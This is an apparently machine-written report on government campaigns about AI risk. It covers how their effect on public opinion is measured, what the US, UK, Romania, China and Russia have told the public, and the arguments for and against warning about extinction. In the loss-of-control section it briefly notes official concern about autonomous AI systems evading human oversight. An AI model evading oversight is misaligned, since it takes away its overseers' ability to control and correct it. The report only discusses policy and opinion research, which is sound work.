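# Government Awareness Campaigns on AI Risk and Their Effect on Public Opinion

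## What an official awareness campaign is and how its effect is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human intelligence, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Criminals already use it to clone voices and defraud families, and faked images circulate during elections. Other dangers are forecasts. Economists debate job losses, security officials worry that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some leading researchers think it could pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. Governments can respond with laws, research money, testing bodies or campaigns that tell people about the dangers.

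There is little direct evidence on whether government campaigns about AI risk change public opinion. Few governments have run such campaigns, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of one. Most of what researchers know about official campaigns comes from health, road safety and similar fields, so applying it to AI means extrapolating.

### What counts as a campaign

An awareness campaign is a planned, public effort to tell people about a risk through advertising, leaflets, teaching or official statements. Rice and Atkin's (2009) textbook chapter, *Public Communication Campaigns*, uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which a campaign has a purpose (to inform, persuade or change behaviour), a large and fairly well-defined audience, a noncommercial aim, a limited period and organised use of mass media, often supported by personal contact. A leaflet sent to every household meets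 this definition, as does a series of speeches planned by a government to alert the public, but a minister's stray remark in an interview does not.

An awareness campaign is a different tool from regulation. Rice and Atkin use the communication scholar William Paisley's distinction between education, enforcement and engineering. In the seat belt example from NSI's *Influencing Public Behavior* (2020), an advert that warns about crashes is education, a law that requires a belt is enforcement, and the reminder chime in the car is engineering. The AI equivalents would be a public warning, a legal duty to test models before release, and a model that refuses to help with a weapon. The tools can reinforce one another, since a campaign can build support for a law.

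AI skills training that teaches office workers to get more out of a chatbot is not an awareness campaign. A school lesson on spotting faked videos teaches both a skill and a danger, so it counts to the extent that it covers the danger. An expert report for policymakers, even one that anyone can download, becomes campaign material only when a government presents its findings to the public.

Charities and companies also run awareness campaigns. Kopfman and Ruth-McSwain's *Public Information Campaigns* describes such campaigns as traditionally run by governments but notes that others use them. The sponsor matters even when the wording is identical, because people judge a warning partly by who gives it. A charity may be promoting a cause, a company may be selling a product, and a government may be trying to pass a bill.

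Rice and Atkin also separate public service campaigns, whose goals most interested parties share, from advocacy campaigns, whose goals some of them dispute. Warnings about voice-cloning fraud look like public service, while warnings about extinction look like advocacy for now, since serious people reject the premise. Topics can move between the categories (the chapter's examples include smoking), but a government that campaigns on existential risk today should expect opposition.

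### Four things a campaign might change

A campaign can change awareness, concern, salience or support for policy without changing the others, but people often say a campaign "worked" without specifying which one it changed. Awareness is whether a person knows of a risk or thinks of it unprompted. Concern is how worried they say they are about it. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others. Support for policy is whether they favour a particular action, such as a licensing law.

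Suppose a government posts a leaflet to every home explaining that attackers could use AI to shut down hospitals. The numbers in this example are invented. After the leaflet, the share of adults who have heard of this danger rises from 35% to 60%, and the share who say they are worried rises from 30% to 36%. When pollsters ask people to name the most important issue facing the country, 2% answer AI both before and after, because people are still more concerned about rents and waiting lists. Support for a law requiring safety tests stays at 62%.

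A campaign can raise awareness of a danger by 25 points without increasing support for a law to address it. Many of the people who learned of the danger may have favoured the law already. Others may have concluded from the leaflets that the government has the matter under control, and some may believe in the danger but doubt the law. An evaluator who measured only awareness would report the 25-point gain, even though a minister seeking a mandate for the law would have no more support than before.

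Many public awareness campaigns on obesity failed to mobilise support for broader policies, according to *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology*. The parallel with AI is loose, since people have first-hand experience of food and weight. Support for regulating AI is also already high in most surveys, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), so a campaign has less room to raise it.

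A rise in public support is not the same as a change in policy. In *From the Director's Desk*, Weiss, then director of the Harvard Family Research Project, wrote that evaluators had "yet to tackle" how to measure a campaign's effect on policy.

### From message to opinion

Before a message can change a person's mind, she has to come across it (exposure), take it in (attention), and believe its source. She then has to believe that the danger is real and could affect her or people she cares about. If the campaign is meant to do more than worry her, she also has to believe that something can be done. Rice and Atkin present a longer version by the psychologist William McGuire, with thirteen steps that run from exposure to urging others to act. The steps don't always happen in order. For example, someone may read a warning closely only because she already trusts whoever sent it.

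A campaign loses people at every step. Suppose that of 100 people who see an advert, 60 pay attention, 30 of those believe the source, 15 of those become more convinced of the danger, and 5 of those conclude that the proposed remedy would help. The campaign has then changed the policy views of 5% of its viewers, though 60% could tell a pollster what it was about. Real losses can be far larger. Rice and Atkin mention a cancer research foundation that ran more than 15 million online adverts in two months and gained nine donors, although getting people to donate is much harder than getting them to agree.

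People's belief in a message can depend on whether it comes from the government. A messenger effect is a difference in response caused by who gives a message, with the content held fixed. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. A government could present AI as a fraud problem, a jobs problem or a threat to human survival. A study in which a scientist talks about extinction and a minister talks about fraud varies both the messenger and the framing, so it cannot separate their effects.

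Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by frightening people, looks at belief in both a danger and a remedy. The leading account is the extended parallel process model, associated with the communication scholar Kim Witte. In this model, a person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would reduce the danger and whether she is able to take it. She deals with the danger if efficacy seems high on both counts, but if it seems low she deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or deciding that the messenger is exaggerating.

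That last reaction can produce a boomerang effect, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction to the one intended. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) pooled earlier studies and concluded that messages combining strong fear with strong efficacy changed behaviour most, but that strong fear could also set off defensive avoidance. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled a larger body of work and found that leaving out efficacy weakened fear appeals but did not reverse their effect. Both drew mostly on risks that individuals can act on, for example by quitting smoking or getting a vaccine.

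AI risks differ in whether individuals can act on a warning themselves. A warning about cloned voices can tell people to hang up and call the person back on a number they know. A warning about human extinction can only suggest collective actions, such as voting, writing to a representative or backing a treaty, and whether these would work depends on governments and companies the reader does not control. Research on fear appeals therefore applies fairly well to campaigns about fraud but poorly to campaigns about existential risk, where efficacy would have to mean confidence in institutions.

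### Why the message does not arrive as sent

The steps above describe one person receiving one message, but most people hear a warning second-hand. Social amplification of risk is the theory that media, experts and institutions strengthen or weaken the public's sense of a risk. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed it to explain why hazards that specialists rated as minor sometimes caused uproar, while serious hazards such as radon in homes and driving without a seat belt drew little interest.

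The social amplification of risk framework uses a metaphor from communications engineering. A signal about a risk passes through "stations", which include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, reporters, campaigners, opinion leaders and friends. Each station drops part of the signal, interprets the rest, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. The volume of information, the amount of dispute around it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises all tend to raise alarm. The public's response then has wider consequences. For example, after a Swiss recall of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, including cheese from French producers who had nothing to do with the contamination.

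Two of their points apply directly to official campaigns. People judge a message and its source together, and they can read something into an official statement that its writer never intended. When regulators announce that a contaminant poses only a very low risk compared with other risks, residents may conclude that the regulators do not care who gets hurt. People could take a government's claim that AI is under control the same way, and a warning of grave danger might lead them to ask why the government let things get so far.

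In their review *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) stress that the framework is not a theory. They report the criticism that it cannot be tested, which would make it useful mainly for explaining events afterwards. They also discuss the objection that the word "amplification" presumes a correct expert estimate, which the public then distorts. The 1988 paper expressly denied that there was a "true" risk of this kind, but the objection has force for AI, where the experts themselves disagree widely.

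Researchers have applied the framework to AI at least once. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and traced the image of AI as an existential risk to experts' public statements rather than to any disaster. The study provides direct evidence about messengers on AI risk, but not about governments.

### Four ways to measure an effect

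A survey experiment shows different messages to randomly chosen groups and compares their answers. One group might read a government warning about AI while another reads about gardening. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the message they read, so a gap larger than chance would produce is an effect of the message. This is the strongest design for establishing cause, and it suits the study of messenger effects because researchers can keep the text the same and change only the name above it. Its weakness is that everyone in the study has to look at the message, usually alone and with no competing stories on the screen, and most studies ask their questions minutes later. The results show how a message can affect people who read it, but they give little evidence of how many people would read it or how much of the effect would remain after a month.

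In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, often with no comparison group. Such a study can show who changed and by how much, but without a comparison group it cannot show why. If worry about AI rises from 45% to 52% during a government campaign, the campaign might be responsible, but so might a widely reported hacking incident in the same weeks. The first questionnaire can also draw people's attention to AI, so that they notice stories about it they would otherwise have skipped.

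Repeated polls put the same question to fresh samples over months or years. Only they directly show where national opinion stands outside a study, but attributing a change to any one cause is guesswork unless the two are very closely timed. The question must also stay the same, because Dreksler, Clare and colleagues found that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers about AI. They also found that the United States had no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI, and that Germany and the United Kingdom had come closest to having one. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) add in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that most survey questions on AI measure what people think about it rather than how they feel or what they will do.

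In a staggered regional rollout, the government starts its campaign in some regions earlier than in others, and researchers compare the changes in opinion. Suppose worry rises from 40% to 46% in the early regions and from 41% to 44% in regions still waiting. The rise in the waiting regions is an estimate of what news and general drift would have done without the campaign, so the campaign's estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3 points. This design comes closest to measuring a real campaign under real conditions. It assumes that both sets of regions would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is a safer assumption if a lottery picks the order. It also assumes that the campaign doesn't reach the waiting regions, which is mostly true of regional television adverts and leaflets but not of a prime minister's speech. If people in the waiting regions see the campaign on the national news, the comparison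 will understate its effect.

Another problem with survey experiments and before-and-after studies is that participants can often guess what the study is about, for example when they read an official warning about AI and are then asked how worried they are. The demand effect is the part of the measured change that occurs because participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers can reduce it by asking the key question days later in a survey that looks unrelated. They can also tell some participants which answer they expect and measure how far the replies shift, which gives a rough upper limit on the demand effect. Repeated polls largely avoid this problem because pollsters do not show people campaign material just before questioning them.

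### What reach does to an effect

A survey experiment measures a message's effect on the people who saw it. The national effect is that figure multiplied by the share of the population the campaign reaches. If 40% of adults see a campaign and it changes the opinion of 5% of them, national opinion shifts by 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. In a country of 50 million adults, that is a million people.

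The 5% has to be a net figure. A campaign that persuades 8% of its viewers and pushes 3% the other way also scores 5%, so the average hides the viewers it pushed away. The 40% exposure figure is also uncertain. Rice and Atkin report that exposure to one global HIV campaign among people aged 16 to 25 ranged from 12% in Kathmandu to 82% in Dakar. The calculation also leaves out people who never saw the campaign but heard about it from a friend or a hostile columnist, and any fading of the effect between the advert and the poll.

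A 2-point shift in opinion is also hard to detect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than 4. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift around the 50% mark, a pollster would need nearly 10,000 people in each poll. Comparing regions requires even larger samples, because it involves subtracting one change from another, and each has its own sampling error. A government could therefore change a million people's opinions without a detectable shift in the ordinary monthly polls.

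## What governments have told the public about AI risk so far

Officials who warn the public about AI mostly warn about things criminals already do with it, such as fraud, faked images and cyber-attacks. In answers to parliament, press releases and expert reports, some have also named loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. Even the UK government, which named this danger repeatedly in 2026, has run no household campaign about it. The evidence below directly shows what governments have said and to whom, but not how it changed opinion.

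### Scams and deepfakes

The most practical official messages are about fraud. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, warned that scammers were cloning relatives' voices to ask for emergency money. It told people to call the relative back on a number they already had. In December 2024 the FBI suggested that families agree on a secret word.

In 2026, Romania's National Cyber Security Directorate produced a guide whose title translates as "Artificial Intelligence and the Manipulation of Human Perception". It worked with the national police, the cyber centre of the Romanian Intelligence Service and the local chapter of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to the Romanian news agency Basilica, the guide explains in plain terms how to spot deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), automatically generated messages and emotional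 manipulation. It also gives advice on checking information and basic security habits.

The partners launched the guide during the awareness week around Safer Internet Day, whose 2026 theme was the responsible use of AI. The guide counts as a small awareness campaign because it was planned and public. People have to visit the directorate's website to read it, in Romanian or English, and Basilica reported no budget or readership target. The guide probably reaches people who already worry about online fraud before it reaches those most likely to fall for it.

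China's government announced a campaign against some of the same dangers in 2026, but its purpose was enforcement rather than public awareness. According to AsiaOne's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse*, the internet regulator said on 30 April that it would spend four months acting against weak security reviews of AI models, unregistered models and poor labelling of AI-generated content. It would also target impersonation, false information and content that harms minors. Officials would remove illegal content and punish the accounts and platforms responsible.

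In Paisley's terms this is enforcement, which can succeed without the public learning anything. News of the punishments might still make people more aware of deepfakes, so it is a possible explanation for any rise in public concern in China in the summer of 2026.

### Unsafe everyday use

In September 2026 the Russian government approved a plan to teach citizens to use AI safely. The Russian news site RZN.info, relaying the state news agency TASS, reported that the teaching will cover the basics of how AI works, its potential risks and rules for safe use.

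The Russian government's stated reason is that existing educational efforts are fragmented, lack a common method and miss some age and social groups. It says Russians therefore get information from different sources that may be contradictory, incomplete or unreliable, and that this disorients them and makes them less effective at protecting themselves.

Researchers could test that claim by giving one group consistent advice about AI scams and another group contradictory advice, then comparing how well each group spots a scam. RZN.info's report mentions no such test. The claim does fit the research on efficacy. Someone who reads in one leaflet that faked pictures have odd-looking hands, and in another that this clue no longer helps, may reasonably give up on both.

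A single official message is an improvement only if it is accurate. Contradictory advice on cloned voices is mostly a nuisance that a good curriculum could fix. But statements about the larger dangers of AI contradict each other partly because experts disagree, and a single curriculum would hide that disagreement without settling it.

It is also unclear how much of the Russian plan covers the dangers of AI and how much covers skills training. RZN.info reported no start date, budget or number of pupils.

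The public awareness working group of Canada's federal advisory council on AI surveyed Canadians and held online workshops in 2021. This was closer to a consultation than a campaign, since the main purpose was to find out what people thought.

### Cyber-attack

In April 2026, UK ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency, warned in an open letter that new AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software, work that used to take rare expertise (IT Security Guru, *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk*, 2026). The letter was public but addressed to business leaders.

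Three months later, on 14 July, the UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of an official assessment of how likely the most serious risks are and how much harm they would do. Officials added seven risks to this edition. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* described five of them: cyber-attacks on water infrastructure, on police communications and on national data infrastructure; interference in democratic processes; and "digital resilience failure". The last covers large technology outages such as the one in 2024 that began with the security company CrowdStrike and disrupted airlines and businesses around the world.

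In the water scenario, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Recovery could take several months, and people could die.

In these scenarios AI makes an existing danger worse. Ministers cited the growing power and availability of AI tools among their reasons for the new cyber risks, and Defence Online (2026) likewise described AI as speeding up the sophistication and spread of attacks. The attackers are still people or hostile states, but AI lets more of them carry out such attacks.

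The government wrote the register for professionals who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities, and it directs households to a separate website. Most people who heard about the register will have heard through the press, which changed the message. IBTimes UK's article explained that AI could help criminals and hostile actors attack water supplies, but its headline described AI itself as targeting them. This is a small example of the social amplification framework, and the difference would matter if a pollster later asked people whether they feared AI or the criminals who use it.

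Alongside the register, ministers announced a national campaign to help households prepare for emergencies. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, launched the campaign, "Be Ready", on 22 October 2026 with its notice *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026), this was the first stage of a three-year campaign.

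UK officials ask people to keep enough supplies at home for three days without normal services. Their list includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking, cash, a torch and a battery-powered or wind-up radio. The UK government's *Be ready for emergencies* suggests checking the cupboards first and adding an item or two at a time. More than 500 charities, businesses, religious groups and other organisations have joined the campaign, according to Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?*.

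The UK government's campaign home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, mentions severe weather and cyber-attacks but not AI. Ministers' remarks at the launch were similar. In Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting talked about wildfires, floods, hostile states and increasingly sophisticated cyber-attacks, and asked how people would cope if the payment systems at their local supermarket went down.

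There is a good reason to leave AI out of the advice. A family needs the same water and torch whether or not the attacker used AI to write the malware, so mentioning AI would give them one more worry and nothing more to do. But a campaign that leaves AI out can hardly raise awareness of AI risk. In July ministers gave AI as a reason for the new cyber risks, but by October the household version of the message mentioned cyber-attacks without AI. Even if "Be Ready" were very successful, researchers would learn little from it about whether governments can change what people think of AI.

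### Loss of control over advanced systems

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government kept all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term one. He did not say that the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, but he said the technology department's own AI risk register did.

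In a second answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously. IBTimes UK described five additions to the July register, none of which is a loss-of-control scenario.

The UK government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26 chronic risks and includes a chapter on the use and capability of AI. Like the register, it is written for professionals.

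The government's most direct public statement came on 12 October 2026, in the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In it, the government named "AI loss of control risk" and explained it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. It promised to consider stronger legal protections for essential services such as hospitals, to look at ways of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and to plan for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. It said these incidents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to.

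Narayan also gave a speech that day, calling for a "whole-society" approach to resilience. His bluntest message was for the companies developing the most powerful systems: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The four measures at the start of the press release did not include a public campaign. Ten days later the same department launched "Be Ready", whose home page did not mention AI.

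There are at least two possible explanations for the gap. Officials may have had nothing useful to tell households about loss of control, since stored water might help after an incident but would not make one less likely. Ministers may also have been reluctant to alarm people, and there is some evidence that they were. Both explanations may be true, and the published documents do not show how much each mattered.

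The *International AI Safety Report* covers loss of control in more depth. Governments commissioned this expert assessment, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, after the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first full edition came out in January 2025. It is written for policymakers, so it is not in itself a public campaign.

### Messages meant to reassure

The UK government took care not to sound alarming when it launched "Be Ready". The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Keir Starmer's government had planned the campaign for earlier in the year, but that his successor, Andy Burnham, delayed it because he was concerned it would look like an overly pessimistic start. The government published the advice on a website and sent parliament a written statement. Jarvis posted about it on social media, but no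 minister was scheduled to appear in public to promote it. Streeting revealed that the launch was imminent only when journalists questioned him at a weapons factory. He later said on television that people should be "alert but not alarmed", and stressed that no specific threat had prompted the advice.

Jean Coussins, who chairs the House of Lords committee on national resilience, argued in *Ετοιμότητα* ("Preparedness", 2026), an opinion article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, that withholding unpleasant facts breeds cynicism and pushes people towards unreliable sources. She wrote that Angela Eagle, then security minister, had admitted to the committee in July that the government did not want to frighten people.

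Sweden sent households an updated leaflet on crisis and war in 2024. In a survey afterwards, 82% of respondents welcomed the leaflet and 63% planned to improve their own preparations. These figures suggest that frank advice need not provoke resentment. They do not show that the leaflet changed anyone's view of the danger, since some of the 63% may have had such plans already. The leaflet was also about war and other crises, so the results may not apply to advice about AI risk.

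Ministers also tend to mention AI's benefits alongside its risks. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the July register to parliament, said that AI gave criminals new opportunities for cyber-attacks and offered significant benefits to the economy and national security. Jarvis's February answer ended similarly.

President Trump went further in September 2026, when he vowed never to "stifle" AI. A president could make that policy promise while believing that the dangers were serious, but many listeners will assume that a leader who saw a grave danger would not talk like that. If so, the vow works as a message about risk, whether or not he meant it as one. Nobody seems to have tested its effect on opinion.

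### What anyone has measured

None of these efforts appears to have a published evaluation of its effect on public opinion. "Be Ready" is too new to have one. Neither Basilica's account of the Romanian guide nor RZN.info's account of the Russian plan mentions any measurement of such effects.

The UK does have a survey that an evaluator could use, the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026). It questioned 10,791 adults between 27 February and 11 May 2026, before the July register and the October campaign. A similar survey questioned 10,536 people in 2025, and the government uses the results to plan its public communications. If the samples behave like random ones, a change of more than about 1.3 percentage points between the two years is unlikely to be due to chance. They may not, because the respondents came from online panels.

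In the same survey, 74% of respondents agreed that people can take effective action to prepare for emergencies, and 61% agreed that they were capable of doing so themselves. Only 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared. These results are a reasonable starting point for a campaign about storms and power cuts, since most people already believe that preparation works and few have done much of it.

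The UK government's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026), the source of these figures, is much less useful for AI. Respondents judged how likely fifteen kinds of emergency were, including war, wildfire, rioting and a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure, but the list did not include an AI incident. If the government repeats the same questions in 2027, it will learn whether more people expect a cyber-attack but not whether more people connect one with AI. Adding an AI question then would be worthwhile, but there would be no answers from before the campaign to compare with.

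Even the cyber-attack figure will be hard to interpret. The share of respondents who thought such an attack was likely to affect their area within two years rose from 39% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, before the campaign existed. If it reaches 45% in 2027, ministers might credit "Be Ready", but one would expect the same rise if the earlier trend continued. Expectations of war also rose before the campaign, from 19% in 2025 to 28% in 2026.

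Comparing nations might help a little, because the campaign directs people in Scotland and Northern Ireland to separate websites. But the 2026 survey included only 1,578 people in Scotland. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the changes in Scotland and England would have to differ by nearly 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scots also see UK-wide news and have their own official preparedness advice, so they are a poor substitute for people who never heard the message.

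## Three views on whether governments should campaign about AI risk

Governments have advised people on cloned voices, but none seems to have run a campaign about people losing control of AI. Some campaigners think this is a serious omission. Others share their fears but expect that most people would be unmoved by a warning about extinction, and critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun think the warnings exaggerate the danger. Only a few of these people were writing about governments, so applying most of their arguments to an official campaign is an extrapolation.

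### Why governments should warn people

Otto Barten, a physicist by training, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021 to tell the public about dangers that could end humanity. He and his colleagues reasoned that few people had heard of these dangers and that the researchers studying them rarely had time to explain them. They expected wider awareness to bring more talent, money and political attention to the problem.

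The eighth of fifteen recommendations in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) is that governments officially acknowledge that advanced AI could cause human extinction and "communicate this risk to their citizens". Parliaments would also question AI executives and leading academics, and politicians would get private briefings. This appears to be the clearest call for governments themselves to warn the public about extinction, but it is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify the message, how it would reach people or how anyone would measure its effect.

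Few others have proposed anything similar. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks), comes close. In *For Strategic Partners*, it asks officials to acknowledge the risk of extinction through government statements, parliamentary declarations and national security assessments. It hopes for heavy media coverage but does not mention adverts or leaflets. A contributor to the daily publication of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that governments can lead with official statements about existential risk in general.

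The simplest argument for a warning is that people have a right to one. Everyone would suffer if a company lost control of a dangerous system, but almost nobody outside the company has a say in whether to build it. The founder of a private awareness campaign says in *Campaign for AI Safety* that "democracy does not work in darkness." Barten's group also proposes referendums on building superintelligence, which make sense only if voters know the danger.

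If people have a right to know about the risks of AI, governments should tell them even if nobody's opinion changes. But people would also have a right to know how uncertain the danger is, so a leaflet that warned of extinction without mentioning that many experts doubt the risk would fail by the same standard.

Campaigners also argue that awareness makes regulation possible. Barten blames low awareness for the failure of laws such as SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asks. SB 1047 is an awkward example, because California's legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Unprompted awareness does remain low, though. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports that about a third of Americans in the group's latest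 survey included AI when asked to list possible causes of human extinction. The group has also found that some people who do not think of AI unprompted still support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, so lack of awareness does not keep them from supporting regulation.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues instead that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. In this report's terms, the issue lacks salience.

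The article also argues that politicians fear public opinion, especially blame for a disaster they had been warned about. If AI risk became a top priority for voters, it says, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to do the work and it takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, made in a handful of factories and housed at known locations. It suggests that concerned citizens contact their representatives in person, noting that over 90% of US congressional staff in surveys said a visit or personal email would help sway an undecided member.

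80,000 Hours addresses this advice to citizens, and it is less clear why a government would follow it. A government that wants to regulate AI can propose a law, and one that does not has little reason to stir up voters who will demand regulation. But a minister who wants a law and faces heavy lobbying might use a campaign to build a mandate, and a smaller country might hope to influence larger ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that a middle power could declare a national emergency over AI companies' use of AI to improve AI, which might legitimise similar steps elsewhere. That would be a very strong official warning, although 80,000 Hours presents it as an example of government action and does not describe an accompanying public campaign.

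The practical argument for government campaigns is that they can reach more people. Barten's group publishes in outlets such as TIME, which reach people who choose to read a news magazine. A government can send a leaflet to every home, as Sweden did about war and other crises. Suppose a magazine article convinces 40% of its readers but reaches only 1% of adults. It shifts national opinion by 0.4 percentage points. A leaflet that convinces 3% of its readers but reaches 60% of adults shifts it by 1.8 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how a much less persuasive message could still change more minds.

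People who oppose warnings worry about panic, depression, passivity, politicisation and the crowding out of other topics. The Existential Risk Observatory's founders replied in 2021 that they had seen little of any of these effects in social media responses to articles about existential risk in outlets such as The Guardian and The Economist. This is weak evidence about an official campaign, because people who comment on such articles are an unusual group, and someone who becomes depressed or passive may post nothing.

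### The government campaigns lawmakers have proposed

The government campaigns that lawmakers have proposed cover AI's everyday uses and dangers. In June 2024 the US senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring the Department of Commerce to run one. According to Nextgov's *Bill would require Commerce to launch AI public awareness campaign* (2024), the bill followed up on a proposal that a bipartisan Senate working group had made the month before. The bill lapsed, and Young, Schatz and two other senators introduced a new version in May 2025.

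The *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to start a campaign on television, radio and the internet. The campaign would explain where people already encounter AI, how to recognise deepfakes and how to avoid scams, with special outreach to older people and other targets of fraud. The bill does not mention extinction or loss of control. It provides no new money, and the campaign would end five years after the bill became law.

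The senators would require the Secretary to collect baseline data, measure the results and report them to Congress every year. The four required measures are the campaign's reach and its audience's engagement, adoption of good practices and satisfaction with the materials. The campaign could meet its targets on all of these without showing whether people had become more concerned about AI or more supportive of regulating it, which is the question the campaigners care about.

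The sponsors also wanted people to use AI more. In FedScoop's *With trust in AI flagging, senators want Commerce to lead education campaign*, Young talks about helping people "maximize the use of it", and another sponsor, Mike Rounds, presents consumer education as a way to keep the country ahead in AI. Schatz wants people to benefit from the tools while watching out for fraud. Someone who wants officials to warn about catastrophe might see such a campaign as closer to promotion than to a warning. In 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* page on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, showed no progress on the bill since its introduction.

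Irish lawmakers have made a similar request. Waterford News & Star's *‘Immediate, co-ordinated’ approach to AI needed across government* describes a parliamentary committee's 85 recommendations, which include a national AI literacy campaign from primary schools to workplaces. The committee also asked for a national AI risk register and a citizens' assembly on AI. The assembly could teach a small group far more about severe risks than a leaflet would, depending on what its members heard.

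### Why a warning about extinction may not move people

Some people who take existential risk seriously think that talking about it is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, start from the apparent failure of such warnings. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement got a great deal of press coverage and other prominent warnings followed, but no mass movement for regulation appeared.

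Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. One is that people avoid thinking about death and, according to terror management theory, respond to reminders of it by defending the beliefs they already hold. A message that AI could kill everyone might therefore get people's attention and then be dismissed. This is the weakest of the three reasons, since the replication project Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of the theory's basic effects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

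People also underestimate exponential growth. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a system that can do one-hour tasks today would do eight-hour tasks in a year and 64-hour tasks in two years. Someone who expected another seven-hour gain in the second year would predict 15 hours, less than a quarter of the right figure. They could accept everything a warning said about current AI and still dismiss its forecast as absurd.

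The remaining reason is that people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest comparisons are films such as *The Terminator*, which make the idea easier to picture but also easier to dismiss as fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues address the objection that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion in 1983. They reply that nuclear war was less remote to viewers than AI risk is now, because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI disaster could give later warnings the reference point they now lack.

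They contrast these warnings with the response to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a lawsuit. Online searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until stories like his appeared in August 2025. They explain this partly by the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Parents could also imagine such a death happening to their own child. Their own message test, in which extinction came last of six themes, is consistent with this explanation.

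Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigns about jobs, children and relationships, and they hope the pressure will produce laws that also help with catastrophic risks. A law prompted by a suicide linked to a chatbot might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help if a later system were dangerous in some other way. They admit that lawmakers could stop at parental controls, which would calm the public without addressing the larger problem.

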